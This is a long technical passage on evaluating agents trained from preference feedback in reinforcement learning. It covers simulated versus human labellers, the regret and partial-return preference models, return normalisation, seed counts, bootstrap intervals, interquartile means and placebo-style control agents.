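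Where the errors fell affected returns greatly, though not always in the same direction. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, agents with 40% uniform errors had a mean true return of 309. The mean was 270 when the same share of errors fell on similar-looking pairs, and 0.04 when it fell on pairs that looked similar and that the reward model also couldn't separate. But on Walker, agents with 40% errors on similar-looking pairs had a mean of 360, against 120 with uniform errors. At an error rate of 10%, errors that depended on the clips led to lower returns than uniform errors in 83% of the comparisons. Each mean comes from five runs and the spreads are wide, so single comparisons may not hold up. Still, the results show that a method that handles random errors may not handle systematic ones. RIME failed to come first in 94% of the cases on HalfCheetah, even though its competitors, including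 PEBBLE, do not filter out wrong labels.

Li and colleagues also used real errors made by a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. They showed pairs of images to three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL and trained agents on the models' preferences. For comparison, they trained other agents on labels with the same overall error rate but uniformly spread errors.

| CartPole teacher | Error rate | Return with the model's labels | Return with uniform errors |
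|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |

The smallest model was wrong almost half the time, yet the agent it taught learned to balance the pole reasonably well. Errors at the same rate ruined the policy when they were spread evenly across all pairs. According to Li and colleagues, most of the model's errors were on pairs of similar images, where a wrong answer does little damage. Suppose a teacher guesses on nine pairs in ten because the images look the same, and is right on 92% of the remaining pairs. Its overall error rate is 45.8%, but it is wrong on only 8% of the pairs where the choice matters. With uniform errors, even the most obvious pair would have a 45.8% chance of a wrong label.

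This evidence is narrow. The advantage appears only for the smallest model. With the two larger models, which had a single run each, the agents did better on uniform errors. On a harder task, in which a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal, the models mislabeled 30% to 46% of pairs and every agent failed, whichever labels it used. Still, the CartPole result shows that an error rate alone is a poor description of a teacher.

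### What happened when people gave the labels

Christiano and colleagues compared human and simulated teachers in 2017. On the simulated robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels worked better. This was apparently because the people were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The researchers didn't investigate why the value of human labels varied so much between tasks.

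Metcalf and colleagues compared feedback from people with feedback from a simulated teacher equivalent to B-Pref's Oracle. The agents had to make a simulated walker stand, walk or run. They received feedback in ten rounds of 100 labelled pairs over the first 190,000 training steps, then continued training until step 500,000. For the human feedback, fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. People could also call a tie or say that they couldn't tell. At each point in training, the researchers divided the agent's true return by that of an agent trained on the true reward. They averaged this fraction over each period and over ten random seeds.

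| Task | People, up to the last feedback round | Simulated, up to the last feedback round | People, afterwards | Simulated, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Labels from people and from the program seemed to work equally well until the last round of labeling, at step 190,000. The agents then trained for another 310,000 steps on learned rewards that no longer changed, and those taught by the program pulled ahead on all three tasks.

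The first round allows the cleanest comparison, because no agent had received any feedback and both teachers labelled the same clips. After 20,000 steps of training on those labels, agents taught by people outscored those taught by the program by 0.66 to 0.54 on Stand, 0.87 to 0.69 on Walk and 1.01 to 0.96 on Run. The clips showed mostly aimless movement. People called many of the pairs a tie, while the program never did, and Metcalf and colleagues think this is why the human labels worked better. Their explanation fits *B-Pref*'s finding that agents can learn more from a teacher that sometimes calls a tie.

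Agreement between the crowd and the program did not predict the difference in returns. In the first round, the crowd's majority answer matched the program's on 75% of pairs for Walk, 71% for Stand and only 58% for Run, yet Run had the smallest difference. Selecting pairs by agreement among the people did not reliably help either. Agents trained on the 100 pairs with the most agreement scored 0.55 on Stand and 0.56 on Walk, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for agents trained on 100 random pairs. On Run they scored slightly higher, at 1.08 compared with 1.01. The 100 pairs with the least agreement gave the worst results on every task. Keeping only the clear cases may therefore remove useful labels.

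It is less clear why the human-taught agents fell behind at the end. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to guide an agent whose behaviour is already close to the target. But the participants agreed with one another more in the last round than in the first. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from about 0.1 to 0.45. If people had been guessing by then, it should have fallen. They may have agreed on a quality that the reward formula doesn't measure. We can't tell from the data, partly because the agents produced different clips after the first round, so the simulated and human teachers were no longer judging the same clips.

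### Do people add up rewards?

Knox and colleagues argue that people don't judge a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. They propose that people judge it by regret, meaning how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available. Write $V^*(s)$ for the most reward that an agent can still expect to collect from state $s$. In an environment without randomness, the regret of a clip that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_H$ is

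$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_H)\Big).$$

A clip has zero regret when every action in it is the best possible. The regret model uses the same logistic curve as the partial-return model, but the clip with less regret is more likely to be chosen.

For example, an agent in a grid might lose 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Two clips start five steps from the goal. In clip A, the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B, two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. Clip A has a regret of $-5-(-2-3)=0$ and clip B has a regret of $-5-(-2-7)=4$, so the regret model predicts that 98% of answers will favour clip A, which is surely closer to what people would choose.

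The two models can also rank the same pair of clips in opposite orders. Knox and colleagues describe one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and another of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward within its clip, so B-Pref's Oracle would choose the clip of the car that is about to crash.

Knox and colleagues tested the idea on people by collecting preferences through Amazon Mechanical Turk for a delivery task on a grid, where reaching the destination added 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracted 50. The regret model predicted these preferences better, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that matched people's interests better. These results come from one simple task without randomness. The regret model also assumes that a viewer can recognise good decisions, which is less likely when the viewer doesn't know the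 task well.

### Fitting the wrong model

Almost all methods fit the partial-return model, whatever the teacher is doing. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) asks what follows if human preferences actually come from regret. The regret of a clip is the negative of the sum of its optimal advantages,

$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s),$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and then acting as well as possible. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any other. If preferences depend on sums of $A^*$, a program that fits them as sums of reward will recover $A^*$ and label it $\hat r$. In the grid example, the true reward is −1 for every step. The learned reward will be 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away from it.

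The mistake can be harmless. In an environment without randomness, the advantages over a complete episode sum to the true return minus $V^*(s_0)$, so they rank episodes from the same starting state as the true return does, and the best policy is the same. The agent may even learn faster, because the advantage at each step immediately indicates whether the action was good.

The partial-return model doesn't determine the learned reward's zero point. If the fitting procedure adds more than 1 to every step in the grid example, an agent can collect positive reward forever by walking back and forth, so it will avoid the goal. Knox and colleagues saw this kind of failure in experiments on grid tasks that end at a goal, where the partial-return model performed catastrophically with both human and synthetic preferences until they added a workaround. A learned advantage also doesn't transfer well to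 a changed environment. If a wall in the grid moves, the reward for each step is still -1, but the best direction may be different, and the learned advantage will still be highest along the old route.

The opposite mismatch can penalise a method designed for human preferences. The usual simulated teacher bases its labels on partial return. In the grid, it labels clips A and B as a tie, so a method that assumes the labels reflect regret will learn that walking away from the goal is as good as walking towards it. *B-Pref* reduces this problem by using tasks whose rewards reflect progress at every step. Even so, a regret-based method that does badly with simulated teachers may do better with people.

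Researchers can also try to change how people answer. Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either the outcome or the quality of the decisions, and that training or the design of the questions can influence which they do. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) follows this up by steering people towards the preference model that the algorithm assumes. According to the paper, regret fits human preferences better, but partial return is still attractive because it makes learning a reward simpler and because so much research builds on it. Steering people this way makes the instructions part of the method, and results from trained participants may not hold for untrained people, so a paper should publish its instructions in full.

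### When a human-taught agent scores low

With an error-free simulated teacher, a low true return means that something went wrong in the learning. With human teachers, it could also mean that the agent learned what people wanted and the true reward formula measures something else.

A simulated teacher's labels can often differ from those of the person who designed its reward. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated drone to fly continuous vertical loops. Their reward favours speed around a target circle and penalises jerky commands and drifting out of the circle's plane. In one experiment, this formula labelled the clips. In another, the person who had designed the reward labelled them, giving 1,000 usable answers in a session that lasted 4 hours and 43 minutes, including training. Excluding the 76 ties, the person and the formula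 agreed on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, when chance would give about 50%.

Judged by the formula, this person would be a teacher with a 39% error rate. Uniform errors at about that rate nearly stopped learning on some of the tasks in Li and colleagues' tests. Yet the agent trained on these labels flew the loop in simulation and then on a real 220-gram drone, so at least some of the supposed errors must have been useful information about how the loop should look. The person also taught an agent to fly a vertical figure of eight, for which no reward formula existed.

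Merk and colleagues conclude that hand-written rewards can't capture what observers value, such as smoothness, timing and the overall impression of a manoeuvre. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes of the disagreement. It had only one annotator, and the paper reports no test of whether this person would answer the same way twice. The disagreement may also come from the limits of what an annotator can see. Merk and colleagues acknowledge that quantities such as energy use and the drone's rotation rates aren't visible, and that judgments depend on the camera angle. The penalty for jerky commands may be similar to the torque penalty that Christiano and colleagues removed because people couldn't see it.

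The 60.7% also affects how to read the paper's headline result. With synthetic labels, the new method reached 88.4% of the return of an agent trained directly on the formula, compared with 55.2% for an older method. This is good evidence that the new method reconstructs the formula better, although each method had only three runs and the results varied widely. Because the formula's designer disagreed with it so often, the result is only weak evidence that the drone flies better loops. Merk and colleagues don't report a return for the human-taught agent. They let the annotator choose which version of it to fly because, they say, no true reward is available when a person is the teacher.

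The same doubt applies to the 0.61 that human-taught agents scored on Stand in the study by Metcalf and colleagues. The agents may have stood badly, or they may have stood in a way that people liked but the formula didn't reward. Asking the crowd to compare them with the agents taught by the program would have helped to show which. If people prefer the agent with the lower return, the formula is at fault, whereas if they prefer the other agent, either their labels didn't convey what they wanted or the method didn't learn it.

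### Matching the teacher to the claim

An experiment should use the kind of teacher that its claim is about. A simulated teacher without errors is enough to test whether an algorithm can reconstruct a hidden reward from a given amount of feedback. The same reward both generates the labels and scores the agent, but this circularity is harmless here because the claim is only about reconstructing that reward. A claim that a method tolerates bad labels needs simulated teachers that make errors. At least one should have errors that depend on the clips, and another should have the same overall error rate but be equally likely to mislabel any clip.

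To claim that a method works better with people than its rivals do, researchers have to train all of the methods on human labels and keep training well past the last round of feedback. They can score the agents by true return if the instructions to the labelers describe the same goal as the true reward function and the clips show everything that the function counts. If the claim is that the agent does what people want, people should judge the finished agent as well as teach it, and a low true return is no reason to reject an agent that they prefer.

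## Measuring, normalising and comparing episodic returns

Whoever gives the feedback, the experimenter still has to measure the trained agent's true return. Papers do this in different ways, and the choice can change the reported return by as much as the gap between two methods. For example, an experimenter may let the agent explore during the test, or may report the best of several results instead of their average.

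### Running the evaluation episodes

The cleanest procedure separates evaluation from training. At fixed intervals, the program pauses training and runs the current policy for several complete episodes in a separate copy of the environment, without updating the policy or the learned reward. It records the true reward at every step and withholds it from the agent. The program should also keep these episodes out of the agent's stored experience and the clips shown to the teacher, because they would otherwise give the agent extra training data.

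*Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) used a protocol of this kind to test a method in which the teacher picks the better clip and also marks the steps that decided the choice. Agents controlling three simulated robots trained for 2 million steps, with a feedback budget of 700 comparisons from a simulated teacher. Every 10,000 steps, the program ran five episodes in an environment with a new random seed (the number that starts a random number generator) and recorded their mean true return. Each run produced 200 measurements from 1,000 episodes. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, testing adds a million steps to the two million used for training, which is practical in a simulator but rarely on a real robot.

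Five episodes give only a rough measurement. If an agent's return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 200, the mean of five episodes has a standard error of about 89. *PAWS* uses 25 episodes, which would reduce the standard error to 40. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that must limit unsafe behaviour, uses 128, which would reduce it to 18. A few episodes per point are enough for a curve with 200 points, because neighbouring points help average out the noise, but a table with one number per run needs more.

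The experimenter also has to decide whether, during the test, the agent samples actions with its policy's probabilities or always takes the most likely one. Sampling tests the policy as it was trained, including randomness that was there only to make it explore. Always taking the most likely action often scores higher, but it can trap an agent in a loop that a little randomness would break. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) noticed that the code of one published algorithm used non-standard evaluation settings, so they also tested it with the standard share of random actions. Either rule is defensible if every agent in the comparison, including the reference agents, follows it.

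Episodes are usually scored by the undiscounted sum of rewards, which is safer than a discounted sum. With $\gamma=0.99$, an agent that earns the same reward at every step of a long episode would get about 63% of its discounted total from the first 100 steps, and a robot that fell over halfway through would lose almost none of its discounted total.

In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) train six policies at once to serve several teachers who want different things. They logged returns during training, while the agents were still exploring, and after every three episodes they recorded the highest return among the latest nine. Taking the maximum favours policies with erratic returns. If returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100, the best of nine is on average about 149 above the mean, but with a standard deviation of 20 it is only 30 above. They justify the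 maximum by saying that each teacher would choose the policy that suits it best, but that is a reason to find the policy with the highest average return for each teacher, not to record its best single episode. They processed all methods in the same way, so their comparisons are still informative, but their returns aren't comparable with averages from other papers.

### The final score and the average over training

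A run with 200 measurements gives a learning curve, but most comparisons need a single number. The last measurement shows how good the finished agent is, but it can be noisy. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, a 2026 paper with 501 checkpoints per run, the return of a typical run with a deep neural network varied over the last 20 checkpoints with a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points, depending on the variant and the task. For the paper's own method, the standard deviation was at most 0.6. The network-based agents' scores differed more between seeds when taken from the final checkpoint alone than when smoothed. Averaging the last ten or twenty measurements removes much of this noise, provided the experimenter fixes the number in advance.

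Averaging the score over the whole learning curve measures how quickly the agent learns as well as how well it eventually performs. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) report both this average and the final score for agents that train on the true reward. On tasks where the agent sees only images, their technique raised the final score by 10% and the average by 17%, so part of the benefit was faster learning.

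In the experiment by Karalus, speed was the whole benefit. Agents with and without the step-by-step explanations eventually reached the same return. Karalus therefore compared them by the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target. With a target of 1 and normalised scores $x_1,\dots,x_K$ from the $K$ measurements, it is

$$\text{gap}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\,1-x_k).$$

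If no score exceeds 1, the gap is one minus the average score over training. Definitions vary, so papers should print the formula they use. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022), for example, describes the gap as the proportion of runs that miss the target, which would count a near miss the same as a complete failure.

For agents that learn from feedback, neither the average return over training nor the final return can replace the learning curve. Adikari and colleagues tested an older method, MORAL, on a one-legged hopping robot. Its true return peaked in the middle of training and then declined steadily, which they attribute to learned rewards that stay fixed while the policy changes. An average over training would have included returns that MORAL no longer achieved by the end, and the final return alone would not have shown the earlier peak.

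### Normalising by reference agents

A true return of 700 may be excellent on one task and poor on another. To compare results across tasks, researchers rescale returns relative to the returns of reference agents. In what follows, $R$ is the agent's true return, $R_{\text{true}}$ is the true return of the true-reward agent, which trains on the true reward by ordinary reinforcement learning, and $R_{\text{rand}}$ is the true return of a policy that acts at random.

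Lee and colleagues divide by the true-reward agent's return:

$$S_{\text{ratio}}=\frac{R}{R_{\text{true}}}.$$

Metcalf and colleagues average this ratio over the points $t$ of training:

$$S_{\text{mean ratio}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{R_t}{R_{\text{true},t}}.$$

Adikari and colleagues use both reference agents in one of their experiments, so that random behaviour scores 0 and the true-reward agent scores 1:

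$$S_{\text{rescaled}}=\frac{R-R_{\text{rand}}}{R_{\text{true}}-R_{\text{rand}}}.$$

The table applies the first and last formulas to two invented tasks.

| Task | Random policy | Agent | True-reward agent | Ratio | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for progress | 50 | 700 | 950 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Penalties for delay | −1,600 | −400 | −200 | 2.0 | 0.86 |

On the first task the formulas nearly agree, because the random policy earns close to zero. On the second task, the agent collected twice the penalty of the true-reward agent, yet the ratio of $-400/-200=2.0$ makes it look twice as good. The rescaled score of $1{,}200/1{,}400=0.86$ correctly ranks it below the true-reward agent.

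The ratio can also change when the task stays the same. Suppose every episode of the first task lasts 1,000 steps and a programmer adds 1 to the true reward at each step. All three returns rise by 1,000 and the best behaviour stays the same, but the ratio goes from 0.74 to $1{,}700/1{,}950=0.87$. The rescaled score stays at 0.72, because the extra 1,000 cancels in both the numerator and the denominator. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant affects neither score. The ratio is therefore reasonable on tasks such as the walking tasks of Lee and colleagues, where rewards are never negative, but it is unsafe in general.

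Averaging ratios over training can also mislead, because the true-reward agent is itself poor early on and small differences then produce large ratios. If the true-reward agent earns 10 at one checkpoint and 1,000 at a later one, while the other agent earns 20 and then 500, the ratios are 2.0 and 0.5 and their mean is 1.25, even though the second agent earned about half as much in total. In the study by Metcalf and colleagues, human-taught agents scored 1.01 on the running task after the first round of labels. The true-reward agent they matched was also at the very start of its training, so the score doesn't mean that they could run.

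Rescaling can hide important differences between agents. If random behaviour is disastrous, every competent agent scores close to 1. On the second task above, the true-reward agent incurs half the penalty of the feedback-trained agent, which a user might care about a great deal, yet their scores differ by only 0.14. Rescaling can also make scores unstable. If the true-reward agent barely beats the random policy, the denominator is close to zero, and small changes in the returns can change the score greatly. It is better to drop such a task, because its scores can't be used to distinguish good feedback from bad. Papers should report the raw returns of all three agents so that readers can check for both problems.

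The scores also depend on how well the true-reward agent trained. Adikari and colleagues gave theirs the same number of environment steps as the agents that learned from feedback, and Lee and colleagues gave theirs the same initial phase of reward-free exploration. Even so, the preference-taught agent in *LEMUR* slightly outscored the true-reward agent in one setting, so the reference isn't an upper limit. Changing the underlying algorithm matters more. When Adikari and colleagues replaced their learning algorithm with PPO, both the preference-taught agent and the true-reward agent learned far more slowly. A PPO agent that matched a PPO reference would score 1 while collecting much less reward than an agent that scored 0.9 against a stronger reference. Methods on the same chart should therefore share one reference.

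### Plotting scores against the feedback budget

Learning curves usually have environment steps on the horizontal axis, but in this field feedback is often the scarcer resource. Lee and colleagues measure how efficiently a method uses feedback by comparing normalised returns under different maximum numbers of queries. Each query budget needs its own training runs. The score of a 1,000-query run at its 250th query cannot be used as the score for a budget of 250, because an agent with that budget continues training after its feedback runs out and might have spread its queries differently.

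Budget curves can cross, and in *PAWS* they cross even when averaged over ten robot-arm tasks. The table gives average success rates for behavioural cloning and for IPL and CPL, two methods that learn a policy from preferences without fitting a separate reward.

| Method | 50 preferences | 500 preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| IPL | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| CPL | 42.9% | 67.6% |

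With 50 preferences, IPL is slightly ahead of CPL, and both are behind plain copying. With 500, CPL leads IPL by almost 8 points. The order of the methods changes somewhere in between, but two points aren't enough to tell where. Testing four or five amounts, each about twice the last, would locate the change much better.

The improvement in behavioural cloning also suggests that the horizontal axis reflects more than the amount of feedback. In this experiment, a larger budget brought more recorded clips as well as more verdicts on them, so part of every method's improvement may come from having more behaviour to copy.

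Plotting returns against environment steps is still necessary, because the ranking of methods at a fixed query budget can change during training. Adikari and colleagues gave agents 300 queries per teacher about clips of 1, 35 or 50 steps. Agents that learned from the shorter clips improved faster at first but levelled off by about 200,000 steps, and those with 50-step clips then overtook them. They also varied the budget from 260 to 5,200 queries per teacher. Returns rose with the budget, though 260 queries per teacher were enough for adequate policies. With two teachers, the total number of queries is twice the number on the axis, and a comparison with a single-teacher method has to account for this.

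The number of queries is also a crude measure of how much work the teacher does. Three hundred comparisons of 50-step clips show the teacher 30,000 steps of behaviour, while 300 comparisons of single steps show only 600. In Karalus's protocol, both methods had 700 comparisons, but the new one also received a mark for every step in both clips, or up to 100 extra marks per comparison. These marks take no human effort when a program supplies them, but Karalus acknowledges that they would demand more mental effort from a person and argues that faster learning may make up for it. To test that claim, a study with people would have to plot the score against minutes of labelling.

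### When return and success rate disagree

On tasks with a clear point of success, such as closing a drawer or pressing a button, the success rate already runs from 0 to 1, so it needs no reference agents to normalise it. This is one reason to prefer it for robot arms, as Lee and colleagues did. However, it is coarser than the return. With 25 episodes, it can change only in steps of 4 percentage points, and its standard error is 8 points for an agent whose true success rate is 80%.

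Success rate and mean return largely agreed in *PAWS*, with some exceptions. On the window-closing task with 500 preferences, one version of the new method succeeded in 98% of episodes with a mean return of 1,358, while CPL succeeded in 85% with a mean return of 1,530. Some of these exceptions may be clerical errors, because for each of three methods, the table of returns lists the same mean and margin of error on two different tasks.

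Return and success rate can really disagree, though, because the rewards on such tasks are dense, meaning that the agent earns something at every step for getting closer to the goal. Suppose one agent finishes the task in six episodes out of ten, earning 1,800 when it succeeds and 200 when it fails. Its mean return is 1,160. Another agent holds its gripper just above the button in every episode, never presses it, and earns 1,300 each time. The second agent has the higher mean return, although its success rate is zero. Adikari and colleagues observed something similar when an arm had to close a drawer, where a rival method, FPbRL, earned reasonable returns without completing the task.

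Return is a better measure than success rate when partial progress or speed matters, or when almost every agent succeeds. Two methods with success rates of 98% and 99% may still differ in how quickly or smoothly they finish. On tasks with no end point, such as walking, return may be the only number available, but it can fail to reflect things a viewer would notice at once. Metcalf and colleagues found that an agent that people had taught to walk was running, with both feet off the ground.

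### Seeds, labels and labellers

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can end with very different returns, because the seed affects the network's starting values, the actions the agent tries and the experience it learns from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction to the field, calls a result from one seed an anecdote rather than an evaluation. In the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, every curve for human feedback came from a single run. Their finding that human labels worked better than synthetic ones on Ant could therefore have been due to a lucky seed.

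If $n$ runs have final scores with a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of their mean is $s/\sqrt n$. With few runs, $s$ is uncertain, so a 95% confidence interval has to be wider than the usual two standard errors on each side. For normally distributed scores, the interval extends $9.0s$ either side of the mean with two runs, $2.5s$ with three, $1.2s$ with five, $0.7s$ with ten and $0.5s$ with twenty. Tomilin and colleagues also found that the intervals on their tasks narrowed quickly up to five runs and slowly after that, so they chose ten.

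Learning from feedback adds two further sources of variation, the choice of labels and the person who gives them. Metcalf and colleagues had labels for 200 pairs in each round but needed only 100, so they drew ten different sets of 100 to see how much the selection mattered. Their study used majority votes, which average out individual tastes, so it can't measure how an agent trained by one person would perform.

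*PAWS* includes a test with ten labellers, each of whom compared 50 pairs per task. Each of the ten seeds used a different person's labels, so the reported spread combines variation between people with variation between seeds. On the button-pressing task, the text ranks one version of the method first, but the table shows the other ahead by 57.2% to 56.2%. Each figure has a margin of 5.6 points, so the difference is too small to rank them.

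To separate people from seeds, an experimenter has to train more than one run on each person's labels. With $L$ labellers, $S$ runs per labeller and $E$ evaluation episodes per run, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\frac{\sigma_L^2}{L}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{LS}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{LSE},$$

where $\sigma_L$, $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_E$ are the standard deviations between labellers, between runs and between episodes. Suppose these are 8, 6 and 20 points on a 100-point scale, with 25 episodes per run. Ten labellers with one run each give a standard error of 3.4 points. Two labellers with five runs each need just as much computing and give 6.1. Going from 25 to 100 episodes in the first design reduces 3.4 only to 3.2. If the aim is a precise average over people, the money should go on recruiting more of them. Two runs per labeller are worth having when the aim is to find out how much people differ.

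When returns aren't normally distributed across runs, researchers often use the bootstrap. They draw $n$ runs at random from the $n$ they have, allowing repeats, compute the mean, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these means gives a 95% confidence interval. If the data are nested, the resampling should be too. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), which trains language-model agents on tasks such as online shopping, draws seeds first and then test items within each seed, because results from the same trained agent aren't independent. A study with human teachers can resample labellers, then runs, then episodes.

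The bootstrap can't make up for a shortage of runs. With three seeds, one resample in 27 (3.7%) consists of the worst seed three times. A 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it stretches from the worst seed to the best. But all three runs fall on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the median only 75% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues also found in tests that bootstrap intervals from three runs were too narrow. *How Much, Then Where* acknowledges this problem with its own three seeds and puts more weight on the new method doing better in all nine comparisons, three seeds in each of three environments.

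### Comparing two methods over ten seeds

Two hypothetical methods, A and B, each have ten runs on the same task. Run $i$ of A and run $i$ of B start from the same seed. The table gives their normalised final scores.

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
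| B | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| B − A | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.08 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Bootstrapping each row gives a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.72 for A and 0.68 to 0.76 for B. Agarwal and colleagues recommend computing an interval for the difference itself, and warn against concluding from overlapping intervals like these that the experiment found no difference. Resampling the ten paired differences gives an interval of about 0.02 to 0.08, which excludes zero. The more cautious bell-curve formula gives 0.01 to 0.09. B is probably better, but the improvement could be anywhere from trivial to substantial.

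Pairing makes this possible because seeds that were good for A were mostly good for B. Without pairing, the interval for the difference would be about −0.02 to 0.12. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses the paired calculation with 50 seeds. The benefit may be smaller for large neural networks, since two runs from the same seed soon diverge, but computing the paired interval takes no extra work. Karalus matched the starting seeds of the two methods, yet judged the results by whether their separate intervals overlapped. The intervals overlapped on two of the three robots, and Karalus called only the third result conclusive. An interval for the paired differences might have made the other two conclusive.

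Now suppose that B's tenth run had failed and scored 0.10 instead of 0.72. B's mean drops to 0.66, just below A's. To limit the influence of such outliers, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. With the scores in ascending order, $x_{(1)}\le\dots\le x_{(n)}$, and $k=\lfloor n/4\rfloor$,

$$\text{IQM}=\frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n-k}x_{(j)}.$$

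With ten seeds, the interquartile mean (IQM) is the mean of the middle six. A's IQM is 0.67, and B's is 0.71 even with the failed run included. B is therefore better by IQM and slightly worse by the other measure. Both results are correct, because B usually does better but has a failure that A doesn't.

In research on feedback, that failure may be the most important result. An agent that exploits a mistake in its learned reward can end up with a very low true return, and if this happens in fewer than a quarter of the runs, the IQM may hide it completely. A performance profile shows it. For every threshold $\tau$, the profile gives the share of runs that score above it:

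$$\hat F(\tau)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[x_i>\tau].$$

All of A's runs score above 0.5, compared with 90% of B's, but 40% of B's runs score above 0.75, compared with 20% of A's. Because the two profiles cross, the choice depends on whether a user can train several agents and discard the bad ones. Without a true reward, the user may not be able to tell which ones are bad.

The IQM also needs enough runs to differ from the mean. With three seeds, $k$ is 0 and the two are the same. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses preferences to correct a faulty reward, first compared five methods on three seeds. It then added six more seeds for every method in all four environments, and with nine seeds the IQM is the mean of the middle five. It is right to add the same number of runs to every method. An experimenter who adds seeds one at a time and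 stops as soon as the interval excludes zero will find differences that don't exist.

### Combining results from several tasks

The case for the IQM is stronger when a study covers many tasks. One task with an exceptionally high normalised score can dominate the mean, while an agent could score zero on nearly half the tasks without lowering the median across tasks. Agarwal and colleagues take the IQM of the pooled scores from all runs on all tasks. For 26 games with five runs each, this means dropping the lowest 32 and the highest 32 of the 130 scores and averaging the remaining 66. To get an interval, the program resamples the runs separately within each game, so every game keeps the same weight.

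"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" shows how unreliable comparisons based on a few runs can be. It reports results from five algorithms, each trained 100 times on 26 Atari games. These agents learned from the game score, but the same statistics apply to agents that learn from feedback. Most published comparisons had used three or five runs. When the researchers drew small sets from the 100 runs, the medians varied so much that one algorithm, DER, may be better than OTR, contrary to the published scores. Even with 100 runs, the medians of two batches from the same algorithm could differ by 20%. The interquartile mean (IQM) had much narrower confidence intervals. The scoring protocol also affected comparisons. CURL's published results had seemed better than DER's, but DER scored far above them under CURL's protocol, which involves taking a maximum.

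Researchers who pool results across many tasks can use fewer seeds for each one. Current work, including that of Nauman and colleagues, often uses five to ten seeds per task with bootstrap intervals. Studies of human feedback often have only two or three tasks, so they need more seeds for each.

Large tables also produce false discoveries. If an experimenter compares two equally good methods on 20 tasks and checks each difference with a 95% interval, on average one interval will exclude zero by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends correcting for this, for example by widening the intervals. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, would require a 99.75% interval for each of the 20 comparisons. A bootstrap with 2,000 resamples, the number used in *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), would leave only two or three results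 beyond each end of such an interval, too few to place the ends reliably. The 50,000 resamples used in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* would leave about 60.

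## Control agents that show whether the feedback did the teaching

Even an accurately measured true return doesn't show whether the agent learned from its teacher or from something else. Experimenters can test this with a control agent, which goes through the same training with the feedback removed or made uninformative, much as drug trials give some patients a placebo.

| Control agent | What it learns from | What a high score would mean |
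|---|---|---|
| Random policy | Nothing | Aimless behaviour is enough for the task |
| Zero or constant reward | The same number at every step | The environment, the data or the algorithm already favours the task |
| Random reward | A random number at every step | Any varying signal is enough |
| Negated reward | The true reward with its sign reversed | The direction of the reward hardly matters |
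| Shuffled labels | Real clips with randomly assigned answers | Querying and reward fitting help even when the answers are meaningless |
| Imitation | The recorded actions, which it copies | The data already contain the behaviour |
| Exploration or pre-training only | Everything that precedes the first label | The agent could do the task before it had a teacher |

Shuffled labels are the closest to a placebo, because the agent still gets the clips, the queries and a fitted reward. If the agent produces new clips as it learns, the program has to answer each new query with a coin toss. Results with the negated reward are easier to misread. An agent that succeeds with it clearly didn't need the original reward, but an agent that fails might have done well with no reward at all, because the negated reward may have steered it away from the task.

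### Benchmarks on which a constant reward is enough

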